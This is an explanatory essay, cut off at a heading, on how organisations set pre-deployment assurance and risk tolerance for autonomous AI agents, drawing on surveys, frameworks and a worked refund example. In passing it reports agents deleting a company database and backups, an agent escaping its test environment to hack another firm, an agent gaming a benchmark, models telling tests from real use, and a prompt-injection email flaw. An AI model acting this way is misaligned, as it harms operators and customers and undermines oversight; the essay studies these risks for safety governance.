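# How organisations decide how much pre-deployment assurance autonomous AI systems need

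## What pre-deployment assurance is, and the range of practice

Pre-deployment assurance is the evidence and argument an organisation puts together before launching a system to show that it is safe enough for its intended use. Aircraft makers gather such evidence from test flights, and banks gather it by running new payment software on dummy accounts. Organisations now need similar assurance for autonomous AI systems, which take actions that affect the world without a person deciding each one. Examples include driverless cars and software agents, which are AI models that work through a task in several steps using tools such as databases, payment systems or a command line.

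Testing costs money and delays the benefit of the system, and some failures appear only in real use. So an organisation has to decide how much evidence it wants before launch and how much it will rely on limits and supervision afterwards. The developer, which builds the system, often shares this decision with a separate deployer, which puts the system to use and may know much less about it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), counts reliance on an outside supplier's agent as a risk factor for this reason.

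### What autonomy changes

If a shop's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a worn pair of shoes qualifies for a refund, an employee still has to pay the money and may catch the mistake. If the chatbot can use the payment system itself, the money is gone by the time anyone reads the conversation. The main check for a system that only answers questions is whether its answers are right, but an organisation deploying a system that acts also has to ask what it can do before anyone notices a problem.

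Mistakes can also grow as an agent works. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes an agent that misunderstands an instruction at its first step and builds on that mistake until it enters an infinite loop. Agents that fix problems in software projects often take more than 40 steps, so a mistake can occur long before its first visible symptom. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs an international scientific review of AI risks, said in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight* that agents can work on a problem for hours or days, and that "more autonomous means less oversight."

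Deployers partly choose how much autonomy an agent has. IMDA distinguishes the range of actions an agent can take, which depends on its tools and permissions, from its freedom to decide how to act. An agent that can read any file on its own initiative but cannot change any has considerable freedom but a small range of actions. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) treats autonomy as a setting that operators can adjust for each task and tool.

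*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) gives an example of a deployer turning that setting down. An agent that looks after a company's data can run a whole workflow by itself, but the deployer has a person approve its consequential actions, including the "backfill", which re-runs old data through the system and can silently damage other data downstream. The paper also defends the deployment by arguing that the agent's repairs are reversible. Reversibility is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because silent damage can be reversed only if somebody notices it in time.

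### A refund agent, and the terms of the decision

In a hypothetical example, an online retailer lets an agent decide 2,000 refund requests a day, averaging $60 each. For each request, the agent reads it, looks up the order, checks the returns policy, and pays or refuses. It handles $120,000 of requests a day and makes a decision every 43 seconds on average.

The agent can wrongly pay a refund or wrongly refuse one. Customers who are refused a refund they were owed will often complain, and the retailer can still pay them. Wrongly paid refunds cost the retailer more, but it is less likely to hear about them because customers rarely report them.

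Some requests will be edge cases, which are rare situations or combinations of conditions that ordinary tests are unlikely to include. For example, a customer might return one item from a three-for-two offer after paying partly with a gift card that has since expired. The retailer will not find every such case, and some wrong decisions will get past its checks. Residual risk is the risk that remains after testing and safeguards, which here is the few bad refunds a day that the retailer still expects. Risk tolerance is how much residual risk the retailer is willing to accept in return for the benefits, such as how much money it will lose to bad refunds to get faster answers and a smaller support bill.

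An acceptance criterion turns that tolerance into a condition that the evidence must meet before launch. The retailer might require fewer than five wrong decisions in a test on 1,000 old requests, and it must set that number before it sees the results. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for an agent's whole life, lists three criteria for the testing stage: no critical failure remains unresolved, the results meet their thresholds, and the responsible party has accepted the residual risks in writing. The third is easy to skip, and it is the only one that records who made a decision.

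A safety case is a structured written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. The retailer might argue in its safety case that the agent is safe enough to decide refunds under $200 on domestic orders, citing the test results, the spending cap and the complaints process. Because that argument is limited to domestic orders, it would not cover the agent if the retailer later let it handle foreign ones.

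Other terms describe ways to use a system before the organisation has full confidence in it. In a shadow run, the system works on live inputs, and the organisation records its decisions without carrying them out. The agent might judge every request for two weeks while staff keep making the real decisions. A staged release starts with a small share of users, tasks or places and expands only when set conditions hold, so the agent might begin with 1% of requests. A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that halts or restricts the system when a measured quantity passes a limit. The retailer could stop all payments if refunds in any hour pass $10,000, twice the average hourly value of requests.

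Human approval means that a person must agree before the system carries out an action. For example, a clerk might have to confirm any refund above $500. Under human supervision, a person watches and can intervene, as when a clerk follows payments on a screen and can pause them. People use the phrase "human in the loop" for both. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) objects that the phrase is too vague, since the human might approve a plan, watch a stream of actions or only investigate afterwards.

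An organisation has to test its arrangements for human involvement as well as the agent. *READY or Not* (2026) sets out a method in which the deployer first specifies the reliability it needs and the risk it will accept. The method then finds the cheapest rule for human involvement that meets those requirements, fixes that rule, and tests the agent and the rule together on cases set aside for testing. An agent that would fail alone can therefore pass with enough human help, and the deployer can see what that help costs.

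### Four positions

Organisations take roughly four approaches to balancing evidence gathered before deployment with safeguards that apply afterwards. Many combine these approaches, but each depends on different assumptions about how bad a failure would be, whether it could be reversed, and how soon it would become apparent.

**Exhaustive testing before launch** makes sense when a failure could be severe, permanent or hard to detect. If a wrong action can kill a patient, little done after launch can make up for it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* calls for the most assurance in uses such as clinical AI and infrastructure control, including formal safety analysis, independent red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) and, where applicable, a regulator's prior approval.

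Testers can't find every failure in agents built on language models. Huo and colleagues point out that the same input can produce different actions on different runs, so passing a test once is weak evidence, and that developers have no widely accepted measure of when they have tested enough. Test results can also mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the review that Bengio chairs, describes an "evaluation gap" between results before launch and behaviour in use, and finds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. An organisation that insists on complete evidence may never launch, depriving itself and its would-be users of the benefit. If it launches believing its tests were complete, the people affected by a missed failure bear the loss, and they may have little other protection.

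With a **launch inside narrow limits**, the organisation accepts that the agent will fail and restricts what a failure can affect. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, takes this approach, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. Failures within these limits should be mild and reversible, so it matters less if nobody notices them immediately.

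Dayos, a software company whose case IMDA describes, set such limits for its own IT support. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets and access requests. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not work on the last 10%, which includes security changes.

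Dayos regards every action in the automated group as reversible and has a reviewer audit a sample biweekly. The assumption of reversibility is probably right for a status inquiry but less convincing for an access request, because revoking the wrong person's access doesn't undo what they have already read.

The limits also have to hold. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker takes over a scheduling component attached to a customer-support agent, then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A retailer that had reasoned from its $60 average would underestimate its possible loss, because the average describes an ordinary day and only a cap on payments limits the loss on the worst day. When a limit fails, the loss can fall on customers and connected businesses that had no say in where the deployer set it.

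**Staged release with automatic stops** lets some failures reach real people, on the assumption that the failures will be few, tolerable and quick to show up in the organisation's measurements. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, tested its coding agents against common failures and attacks, then gave them first to its own employees, for use on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. Developers in other agencies come next, followed by outside contractors, according to IMDA. If the assumption is wrong, the early users bear the loss. At GovTech, those users were at least staff the agency could train.

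Small rollout stages are unlikely to reveal rare failures. At 1% of traffic, the refund agent handles 20 requests a day. A fault that affects one request in 10,000 would take 500 days to appear, on average, and a circuit breaker can respond only after the fault occurs.

**Launch with repair afterwards** relies on users and outside researchers to find faults. This works tolerably when failures are mild, people report them quickly, and a fix undoes the harm. According to IMDA, OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can answer customers or debug code, "was launched with limited security controls". IMDA advises organisations not to run it in its default form on systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions. In effect, the deployer has to supply the assurance that the developer left out. If the deployer doesn't know this, it and its customers bear any resulting losses.

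Patching a deployed system can work well to fix the fault itself. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, through which a specially written email could expose private data without the user clicking anything. Researchers reported the flaw publicly and Microsoft patched it. A patch like this protects later users but cannot recover data that has already leaked.

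### When later protection cannot replace earlier evidence

Evidence before launch and protection after it are partial substitutes. For wrong payouts by the refund agent, the arithmetic is short:

loss = wrong payouts per day × average payout × days until someone stops them

If 2% of decisions are wrong payouts of average size, the retailer loses 40 × $60, or $2,400, a day. If the retailer takes ten days to notice and stop them, it loses $24,000. Halving the error rate through better testing would cut this loss to $12,000, as would halving the delay through better monitoring. The retailer can reasonably buy whichever is cheaper, provided it has checked that the monitoring works.

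The calculation holds only if harm builds up gradually, falls on the retailer, and is small enough for the retailer to absorb. For many systems, at least one of these conditions is not met.

Irreversible harm is the clearest case. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and researchers, classes financial transactions, deleting data and sending communications as irreversible in *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*. By that standard, the refund agent's routine refunds are irreversible. A lost $60 is bearable, though, which is why Partnership on AI considers reversibility together with the stakes. Later protection cannot substitute for pre-deployment assurance when one irreversible act does more harm than the victim can absorb, or when the release itself is permanent. For example, developers of open-weight models publish the trained model for anyone to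 download, and as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, they cannot recall it.

An autonomous system can also do harm before anyone could detect it. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, along with the backups stored on the same volume. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent did this with a single command and that the outage lasted 30 hours. The account comes from the company's founder, Jeremy Crane, who blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane said that the cloud provider's interface did not ask for confirmation and that the agent had access to credentials with broad permissions.

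Nine seconds was too short for a supervisor watching a screen to help. A confirmation step, narrower permissions or backups stored elsewhere might have helped, but the company and its provider would have had to set them up and check them beforehand. The refund agent normally works more slowly. But if a fault or an attacker made it pay thousands of claims in a few minutes, a daily review would come too late, so the retailer should test its hourly stop before launch.

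The remaining condition is harm to people who did not agree to the trial. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, records that the PocketOS outage also harmed the company's customers. Other examples are a pedestrian near a driverless car and an applicant whom a bank's loan agent wrongly turns down, who may never learn that the refusal was a mistake. In such cases the organisation saves money by testing less while other people bear the harm if the system fails, so its own risk tolerance is a poor guide to how much evidence is enough.

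This means that the organisation needs stronger evidence than its own losses would justify. It can't be required to get consent from everyone affected before launch, since some residual risk always falls on outsiders. Compensation narrows the gap between the organisation's losses and other people's where it can find those it harmed. The retailer can repay customers who complain about a wrong refusal, but some will give up without complaining, so it should look for wrong refusals before launch.

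## What organisations that use AI agents do now

Most organisations that use AI agents give them short tasks, restrict what they can access and have a person check their output. Few have tests they would trust to replace that person. The evidence comes mainly from interviews and surveys of volunteers, so it shows which practices are common more reliably than how common they are.

### How long agents work alone

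Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, give the most detailed account of agents in everyday use. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. They analysed the 86 survey responses that described a system in live use or in a pilot. The interviewed teams' agents do jobs such as preparing insurance approvals for clinicians, helping sales staff with customers and resolving software faults.

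In the survey, 68% of agents run at most 10 steps before a person intervenes, and 47% run fewer than five. Respondents could skip any question and only 60 answered this one, so 68% is about 41 agents. Similarly, in 16 of the 20 interview cases, the team had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. The insurance agent, for example, completes each task by itself but has a fixed goal and follows a fixed order: it looks up a patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks.

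An agent with a low step count can still be loosely controlled. The refund agent needs only four steps to handle a request, so it would fall into the shortest group even if no clerk ever approved a payment. The count measures how long an agent works alone, but the retailer's possible loss depends much more on what the agent can do in the last step.

The study also has a selection problem, which its authors partly acknowledge. They began recruiting through their own professional contacts, most of the interviewed teams are in the Americas, and companies with something to hide could decline to take part. The study covered only agents that had reached users, with no comparison group of abandoned projects. It can therefore show that working agents are usually simple and closely supervised, but not that simplicity and supervision are why they work.

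Its data are also old for this field. Many of the interviewed teams were using Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, and much more capable models have come out since. Agents may well run for longer now. But a later interview study, *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), still found companies limiting their agents. It rated each company's most advanced production use on a scale from 0 to 5, and placed seven companies at level 1, four at level 2 and one at level 3.

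At level 2, agents wrote documentation, reviewed code and analysed faults, and people or automated checks examined the output before anything else depended on it. No participant described an agent completing a whole stage of the software process by itself. The companies had access to capable agents, but their level depended on whether they could restrict an agent's information and outputs well enough to connect it to live systems. None of the twelve companies was at level 4 or 5, though twelve is too few to estimate what share of the market is at each level.

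### Limits that make failures cheaper

Pan and colleagues asked respondents to rank their difficulties. Of the 29 who answered, 11 (38%) ranked core technical performance first, a category that includes reliability. The interviews suggest that many agents are in use despite reliability problems because teams limit how much damage an unreliable agent can do.

The simplest way to limit the damage an agent can do is to give it read-only access. One team's agent investigates faults in live software and writes a report, and an engineer decides what to change. A wrong diagnosis can still waste the engineer's time, but the agent can't break the system it is diagnosing.

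Some agents have to write or change things to be useful. Three of the teams run such agents in a **sandbox**, a separate environment where changes do not affect the live system, and apply rule-based checks before copying any change to the live system. The protection depends on how good the checks are, so these teams have moved some of their testing from before launch to before each change goes live.

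A **restricted interface** gives the agent a small set of functions written by engineers, and no direct access to the underlying system. The retailer could give its refund agent one function that pays up to $200 to the card used for the order. The agent could still choose the wrong customer or the wrong amount, but it couldn't send $5,000 to a new account. Another team gives the agent the same **permissions** as its user, so an agent working for a clerk can open only what the clerk can open. This helps less when the user has very broad access. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had found credentials with that level of access.

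Many teams also start with **internal users**. Employees are the main users of 52% of the surveyed agents, and outside customers are the main users of 40% (67 responses). Interviewed teams said they launched internally first because mistakes have smaller consequences there and someone nearby can correct them. This is a sensible first stage, but it doesn't test the agent on a representative sample of the public. Staff trying out the refund agent would probably submit few fraudulent claims, though fraud may be the retailer's largest source of bad refunds.

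For agents that deal with customers, the teams fix the order of actions, limit the agents to a set list of documents and require a person's approval at critical steps.

These limits improve correctness more than security. The interviewed teams told Pan and colleagues that they prioritised output quality and relied mostly on the same limits for security. Yet 69% of the surveyed agents retrieve confidential or sensitive data, and a read-only agent can still show a customer's records to the wrong person, even though it can't delete them.

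Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) describes similar restrictions in September 2026, two months after an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The article gives no sign that companies had dropped these limits as models improved, but it is weak evidence because it relies heavily on executives at technology firms, some of which sell security or services.

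### What they test before launch

Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with known correct answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring of the live system and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions and the team compares the results. All of these methods need real users, so a team that depends on them gets much of its evidence after launch.

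The other five teams built their own benchmarks. One had experts label the correct answers from scratch, and four adapted material they already had, such as logs, old test cases and support tickets. The retailer is well placed to adapt its own records, since it has thousands of past refund requests and the decision made on each. It would need to recheck some of those decisions, because the clerks will have made mistakes too.

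Human review was the most common way of checking an agent's outputs in the survey. 74% of respondents said that experts, operators or users validate the outputs, 52% said they use a second language model as a judge, and 42% said they use fixed rules. Respondents could choose more than one method. Only 31 people answered, so even in a random sample the true figure could easily be 15 points higher or lower than 74%. That figure also combines experts grading outputs during development with staff approving the agent's suggestions in live use, so it doesn't show how much checking happened before launch.

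Interviewed teams that used a model as a judge always kept people involved. The judge scores its confidence in each response, and experts review the low-confidence ones. In some cases they also review a random sample of the rest, which can catch mistakes the judge made with high confidence that experts would not otherwise see.

Only 39% of respondents had compared their agent with whatever it replaced, and 26% said that no meaningful comparison existed. This is a serious gap because, if the refund agent gets 2% of requests wrong, the retailer can't tell whether that is an improvement until it knows how often its clerks are wrong.

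For *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) reviewed the code, settings, documentation and tests of 157 open-source agent projects as they stood in May 2026, rather than asking people about their tests. Each project had at least 100 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, a rough sign of popularity.

Controls on the agent's actions were common. In 148 projects the agent can run commands on the computer that hosts it, and 137 of those (93%) have some form of approval or authorisation. About 70% have sandboxing. Tests of how the agent behaves under pressure were much less common:

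| Type of test | Share of the 157 projects |
|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or exercises resembling red-teaming | 49.7% |
| Tests of prompt injection and similar attacks | 5.1% |

Prompt injection is an attack in which text on a web page or in a file redirects the agent. Eight projects test for it or for related attacks. Of the projects that Dai and colleagues judged to need such tests, 97.8% had none.

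They conclude that tests rarely target boundary failures (the agent goes somewhere it shouldn't), adversarial failures (someone tricks it) and multi-step failures (a problem appears only over a sequence of actions). Their counts strongly support this for adversarial failures, but less so for the others. They found security tests in 60.5% of projects, and some of these tests do check boundaries. For instance, the project browser-use tests that its agent stays off prohibited websites. But they count a project as having a type of test if it has even one, so many of the projects with security tests may leave most of their boundaries untested.

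The 93% for approval probably overstates how often a person is involved. Dai and colleagues group human confirmation with authorisation methods such as access tokens, which give a program access without anyone looking at what it is about to do. They also flagged 123 projects in which an action that is checked in interactive use might be reachable through another route, such as an automatic mode. These cases still need investigation to confirm whether they are faults.

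The study covers only what developers publish. A company that adopts one of these projects may add private tests, and a control that appears in the code may not work. The reviewers also did not measure how consistently they applied their categories. Even with these limitations, eight projects out of 157 still seems low, since the developer is usually best placed to write such tests.

Companies that buy an agent often have even less evidence to rely on. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covered 30 widely used agents and found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. Only four agents came with an agent-specific safety evaluation. Some developers have surely run tests they did not publish, but a deployer can't base its own case on results it hasn't seen. It has to test the agent itself, obtain the results privately or keep the agent away from anything important.

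### Whether a passed test is enough

An organisation can run tests without letting the results determine what goes live. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) compares the July and August results of surveys on this that VentureBeat, a technology news site, ran with companies. The August survey had 140 respondents.

Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 56% allow some production changes on automated test results alone or are building towards it within a year, down from 75%. The share that expect to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

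Companies' practices are unlikely to have changed by about 20 points in a month. The two surveys used separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to answer. The share of respondents with the final say on buying AI also rose, from 44% in July to 53% in August. That does not explain the fall, because these buyers were more permissive than average in both months, and their own figure fell from 88% to 61%.

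But the samples probably differed in other ways. Reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% over the same month, and over a quarter of the market is unlikely to have adopted them in that time.

The figures also combine current practice with plans. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (July 2026) gives a breakdown for 157 organisations, which appear to be the same July sample with those that have no autonomous agents included. Of these, 34% already allowed such changes for low-risk agents and 33% were building towards it. In August, the figures were 27% and 20%, so most of the fall was in plans. The seven-point drop in current practice is small enough to be chance in samples of this size.

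The safest reading is that about three in ten of these organisations let some low-risk changes through without human review, and that in both months most did not. The question was about putting changes into live systems, so the answers don't show how many companies would let an agent pay a refund without human approval.

Respondents have reason to be cautious. Among those whose organisations test before launch, 61% said in the August survey that an agent, or another feature built on a language model, had passed internal tests and then caused a failure in front of customers in the previous 12 months. The July figure was 50%, and a quarter had seen it more than once. These figures count respondents who reported any such failure, not the share of launches that failed, so a company with one bad launch out of 50 counts the same as a company whose only launch went badly. A "failure" could also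 be a rude reply or a lost payment. Still, enough respondents have had this experience to explain why only 5% in July said they fully trusted automated evaluation.

Their most common complaint was that test results align poorly with real outcomes. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells an extreme case from the computer scientist Ion Stoica. A coding agent made a simple database about six times faster and passed the tests, but it did so by calculating the predictable answers instead of storing data.

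Good tests also go out of date. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports on VentureBeat's October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the previous year, 47% of the respondents' companies had replaced the model in a live system but kept the rest of the application. Of those, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% needed more than a month. Only 13% found the replacement almost as simple as changing settings.

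Pan and colleagues heard the same in their interviews, where one team kept an old model running next to the new one because the update broke its workflows. An organisation that tests thoroughly once and then changes the model has evidence about a system it no longer runs. If it expects to change models every year, it should budget for testing every year. Exhaustive testing therefore costs more than a single launch suggests, which makes permanent restrictions more attractive, since they mostly still apply after a change of model.

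### A choice made for want of tests

Most of these organisations come closest to launching agents within narrow limits, usually with a person checking the results. Most of the interviewed teams had no benchmark, so they were not testing exhaustively. Many start with a small or internal group, but a staged release with automatic stops also needs a measurement to trigger the stops. In VentureBeat's July survey, only about a quarter of organisations ran real-time quality checks on live traffic. The rest could still stop an agent based on a simple measure such as total spending, but they would struggle to stop one that was making bad decisions while working at its normal rate.

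Some companies may have ended up fixing problems after launch without planning to, because they launched based on their test results and did not check quality in live use. The surveys do not show how many companies did this.

It is harder to tell whether most organisations chose narrow limits. Pan and colleagues think they did. They say teams deliberately trade some capability for control, and that human involvement may last as a design principle even once agents improve. The interviews support this well, since teams explained why they preferred fixed workflows and simple methods.

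The same interviews contain evidence for the less flattering explanation. In seven of the 20 cases, the team had incomplete test coverage and had to rely on expert review while it built a test set from scratch. Two teams spent months collecting and labelling data. The insurance team learns of some mistakes only when they cause financial losses or delay approvals for patients. These teams chose to restrict their agents, but they had no evidence to justify fewer restrictions.

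Agents whose work is easy to check can help separate the two explanations. If teams restrict agents on principle, they should restrict these too, but if they do it for lack of tests, they should give these more freedom. Software is one such case, because developers can check a program by compiling it and running its tests. Pan and colleagues name two interviewed teams with this kind of quick check. One of them was the only interviewed team that let its agent explore without a set workflow, though it still kept the agent in a sandbox. One team is very little evidence, but it fits the lack-of-tests explanation better. A third of VentureBeat's July respondents were working to remove human review, which also fits that explanation because it suggests they saw the review as temporary.

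The effort that oversight takes also matters. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview-style study of software developers who use agents heavily, found that they set limits beforehand, plan with the agent, watch it work and review the results. They aimed for oversight that was efficient rather than perfect. These developers were early adopters in well-resourced organisations, so typical users probably check less. Some participants in *Agentic AI in Industry* feared losing track of their own code as agents produced it faster than people could review it.

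If a clerk needs two minutes to check each refund, checking all 2,000 a day would take the retailer about 67 hours, which is full-time work for eight or nine people. The retailer would then have a strong incentive to check fewer refunds, whether or not a test result justified it.

Most organisations seem to have chosen their limits, but mainly because they lacked the tests to support a wider launch, so their caution is a poor measure of their risk tolerance. A team that doesn't know its agent's error rate can't judge whether that rate is acceptable. A company that now requires approval for every refund might accept a 1% error rate if it could show that the rate was really that low.

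## Setting the risk that will be accepted

A team that has measured its agent's error rate still has to decide what rate it will accept. The acceptable rate depends on how much harm an error could cause, so the team should first classify the system by its potential harm. The team can then choose an acceptance criterion and work out whether more testing would be worth the delay.

### Sorting by possible harm

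Five properties matter most: the severity of the worst plausible harm, whether it can be undone, how many people it could reach, how soon somebody would notice, and how freely the agent can act. Severity and the number of people determine how much harm one failure does, and slow detection multiplies that harm, as in the earlier calculation for wrong payouts. Freedom to act matters because an agent that chooses its own steps can get into situations that nobody tested.

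Car makers already sort hazards in a similar way. Under ISO 26262, an international safety standard for faults in vehicle electronics, engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, by how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and by whether the driver or someone else could still control it. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) points out that the standard gives no explicit figure for how much risk may remain. The control rating also assumes a driver. For a software agent, speed of detection matters in much the same way, because nobody can step in before noticing the problem.

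Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* lists the factors in Singapore's framework for software agents. They include the sensitivity of the field and the data, links to outside systems, the scope and reversibility of the agent's actions, the agent's autonomy, and the complexity of its task.

Rating each of an agent's actions separately is usually better than rating the whole system once. The refund agent pays refunds and also reads customers' records. A wrong refund is a small, capped loss, but a leak of records could affect thousands of customers, nobody could undo it, and the retailer might not find out for weeks. If the retailer averaged the two into a "medium" rating, it would probably test refunds more than necessary and access to records too little.

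### Four published schemes

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades an agent by its user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user and agent collaborate, and at level 3 the agent plans and does the work but consults the user about preferences and direction. The user becomes an approver at level 4 and an observer at level 5. The level is a design decision, so a developer could use the same model and tools to build an agent at any of the five levels.

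The scheme fits the refund agent a little awkwardly. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. Here that is the customer, who can't approve or stop anything. The scheme works if the retailer's clerk counts as the user instead.

*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) proposes five readiness levels for company agents. A level 0 agent stays in a sandbox, a level 1 agent retrieves and summarises information, and a level 2 agent prepares actions for a person to approve. A level 3 agent carries out limited actions by itself. A level 4 agent carries out approved workflows under continuous monitoring, with records complete enough for someone to replay each decision.

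Sure also scores the controls around the agent, again from 0 to 4, in 12 areas such as authority, tool safety and behaviour on failure. A control that depends on human review scores 1, while one that software enforces as the agent runs scores at least 3, which is the minimum for high-risk areas before launch. Relying on a clerk to check large refunds would therefore score 1, but a payment system that blocks them until the clerk agrees would score 3 or more. Sure calls for more evidence for an agent that can initiate refunds than for one that summarises a public help page.

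In *AI-GRACE*, Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026) have the organisation authorise an agent's level of independence last, on a scale from 0 (assist) to 4 (broad tasks under supervision). The organisation first states what the agent is for and which obligations apply. It then looks for risks in seven domains: value to the organisation, the agent's behaviour, harm to people, cybersecurity, privacy, resilience, and legal or policy breaches. It uses these risks to decide what to test, restrict and record. Cuneo and colleagues warn that the level is not a "measure of risk". The detailed list of permitted actions, limits and approvals takes precedence over it.

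IMDA distinguishes an agent's range of actions from its freedom to decide. It also describes four degrees of human involvement, from a person approving every action to a person observing, perhaps with an audit afterwards. IMDA revised the framework in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies.

The table shows where each scheme would put the refund agent if it can pay refunds of up to $500 by itself and needs a clerk's approval for larger ones.

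| Scheme | What it grades | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role, 1 to 5 | 4 (approver), if the clerk counts as the user |
| Sure | Readiness to act, 0 to 4 | 3, or 4 with full monitoring and replay |
| Cuneo and colleagues | Authorised independence, 0 to 4 | 3 up to $500, 2 above it |
| IMDA | Range of actions and freedom to decide, separately | Can make payments; a person approves critical steps |

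The schemes are more useful as checklists than as measurements. Sure's worked cases are illustrative. Cuneo and colleagues use a fictional bank, and say that only empirical testing can show whether their method improves decisions.

### Where a single autonomy score misleads

Feng and colleagues give an example of an agent that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator, so it has high autonomy and can do very little. Another agent has less autonomy because it often stops to ask its user for feedback, but it has many tools and could do far more damage. An organisation that set its testing budget by autonomy alone would spend more on testing the less dangerous agent.

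The score can also stay the same while the risk changes. If the retailer raised the refund agent's limit from $500 to $5,000, or had it handle ten times as many requests, Cuneo and colleagues' scheme would still put its unapproved payments at level 3. Cuneo and colleagues also note that an agent at the other end of the scale, which only recommends actions, can still do serious harm if people follow its advice.

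Sure's readiness levels have a different problem, which is that they measure two things on one scale. From level 0 to level 3, a higher number mostly means that the agent may do more, which raises the possible harm, but the step from 3 to 4 mostly means that the organisation has better controls, which lowers it. A manager who sees only "level 4" can't tell whether the agent is powerful, well controlled or both.

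An autonomy level is still a convenient way to tell staff what an agent may do without asking. To decide how much evidence to collect, the retailer should use the five properties and set the standard for each action by its worst credible failure.

### Choosing the acceptance criterion

Organisations can choose from five main kinds of acceptance criterion, and the same agent can pass one and fail another. Suppose the retailer rechecks a sample of old decisions and finds that its clerks wrongly pay 1 request in 250, and its best clerks 1 in 400. On 2,000 requests a day, the clerks' error rate would produce eight wrong payments, and the best clerks' rate five. An agent that wrongly pays 1 in 200 would make ten, and one that wrongly pays 1 in 500 would make four.

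#### No worse than a competent human

Several rules for automated vehicles set the acceptable risk by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) found that UN and EU rules treat a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than in a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar standard, that of "careful and competent human drivers".

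A competent driver is a stricter standard than an average one, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. A competent driver's performance is also harder to measure, because crash statistics cover everyone. Nolte and colleagues note that the UN rule does not specify what to compare, which could be crashes, broken traffic rules or effects on traffic flow. Similarly, an agent that wrongly pays 1 request in 300 does better than the retailer's average clerk but worse than the best ones, so the retailer has to state in advance which clerks the agent will be compared with.

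The public may not accept an autonomous system that is only as safe as a human. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Nees in which most people rated their own driving as above average. A car that is safer than the average driver does not sound safer to them than their own driving. The review also cites experimental evidence that people want machines to be substantially safer than humans before accepting them.

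#### Better than the current system on balance

Here the organisation adds up all the harm and compares the total with the total today. In driving, engineers call this a positive risk balance. A close relative is the French rule *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good". *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes how to estimate the total:

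risk = sum over all scenarios of (how often the scenario occurs × chance of a crash in it × severity of the crash)

This criterion is appealing because it counts everything in one figure, but that figure can hide an increase in harm to one group. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, imagine a technology that halves road deaths but doubles deaths among pedestrians. If 100 people die now, including 20 pedestrians, 50 would die afterwards, including 40 pedestrians. For the retailer, the equivalent would be an agent that makes fewer mistakes overall but wrongly refuses twice as many customers who paid by gift card.

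The comparison also needs a sound baseline, which Koopman and Widen consider hard to establish for human and automated driving. Baselines also change over time. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that the US traffic death rate fell from 3.35 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1976 to 1.20 in 2024. A car that only matched the drivers of 1976 would now be nearly three times as deadly as the average. The retailer should likewise recheck its clerks from time to time rather than rely on one old sample.

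#### As low as reasonably practicable

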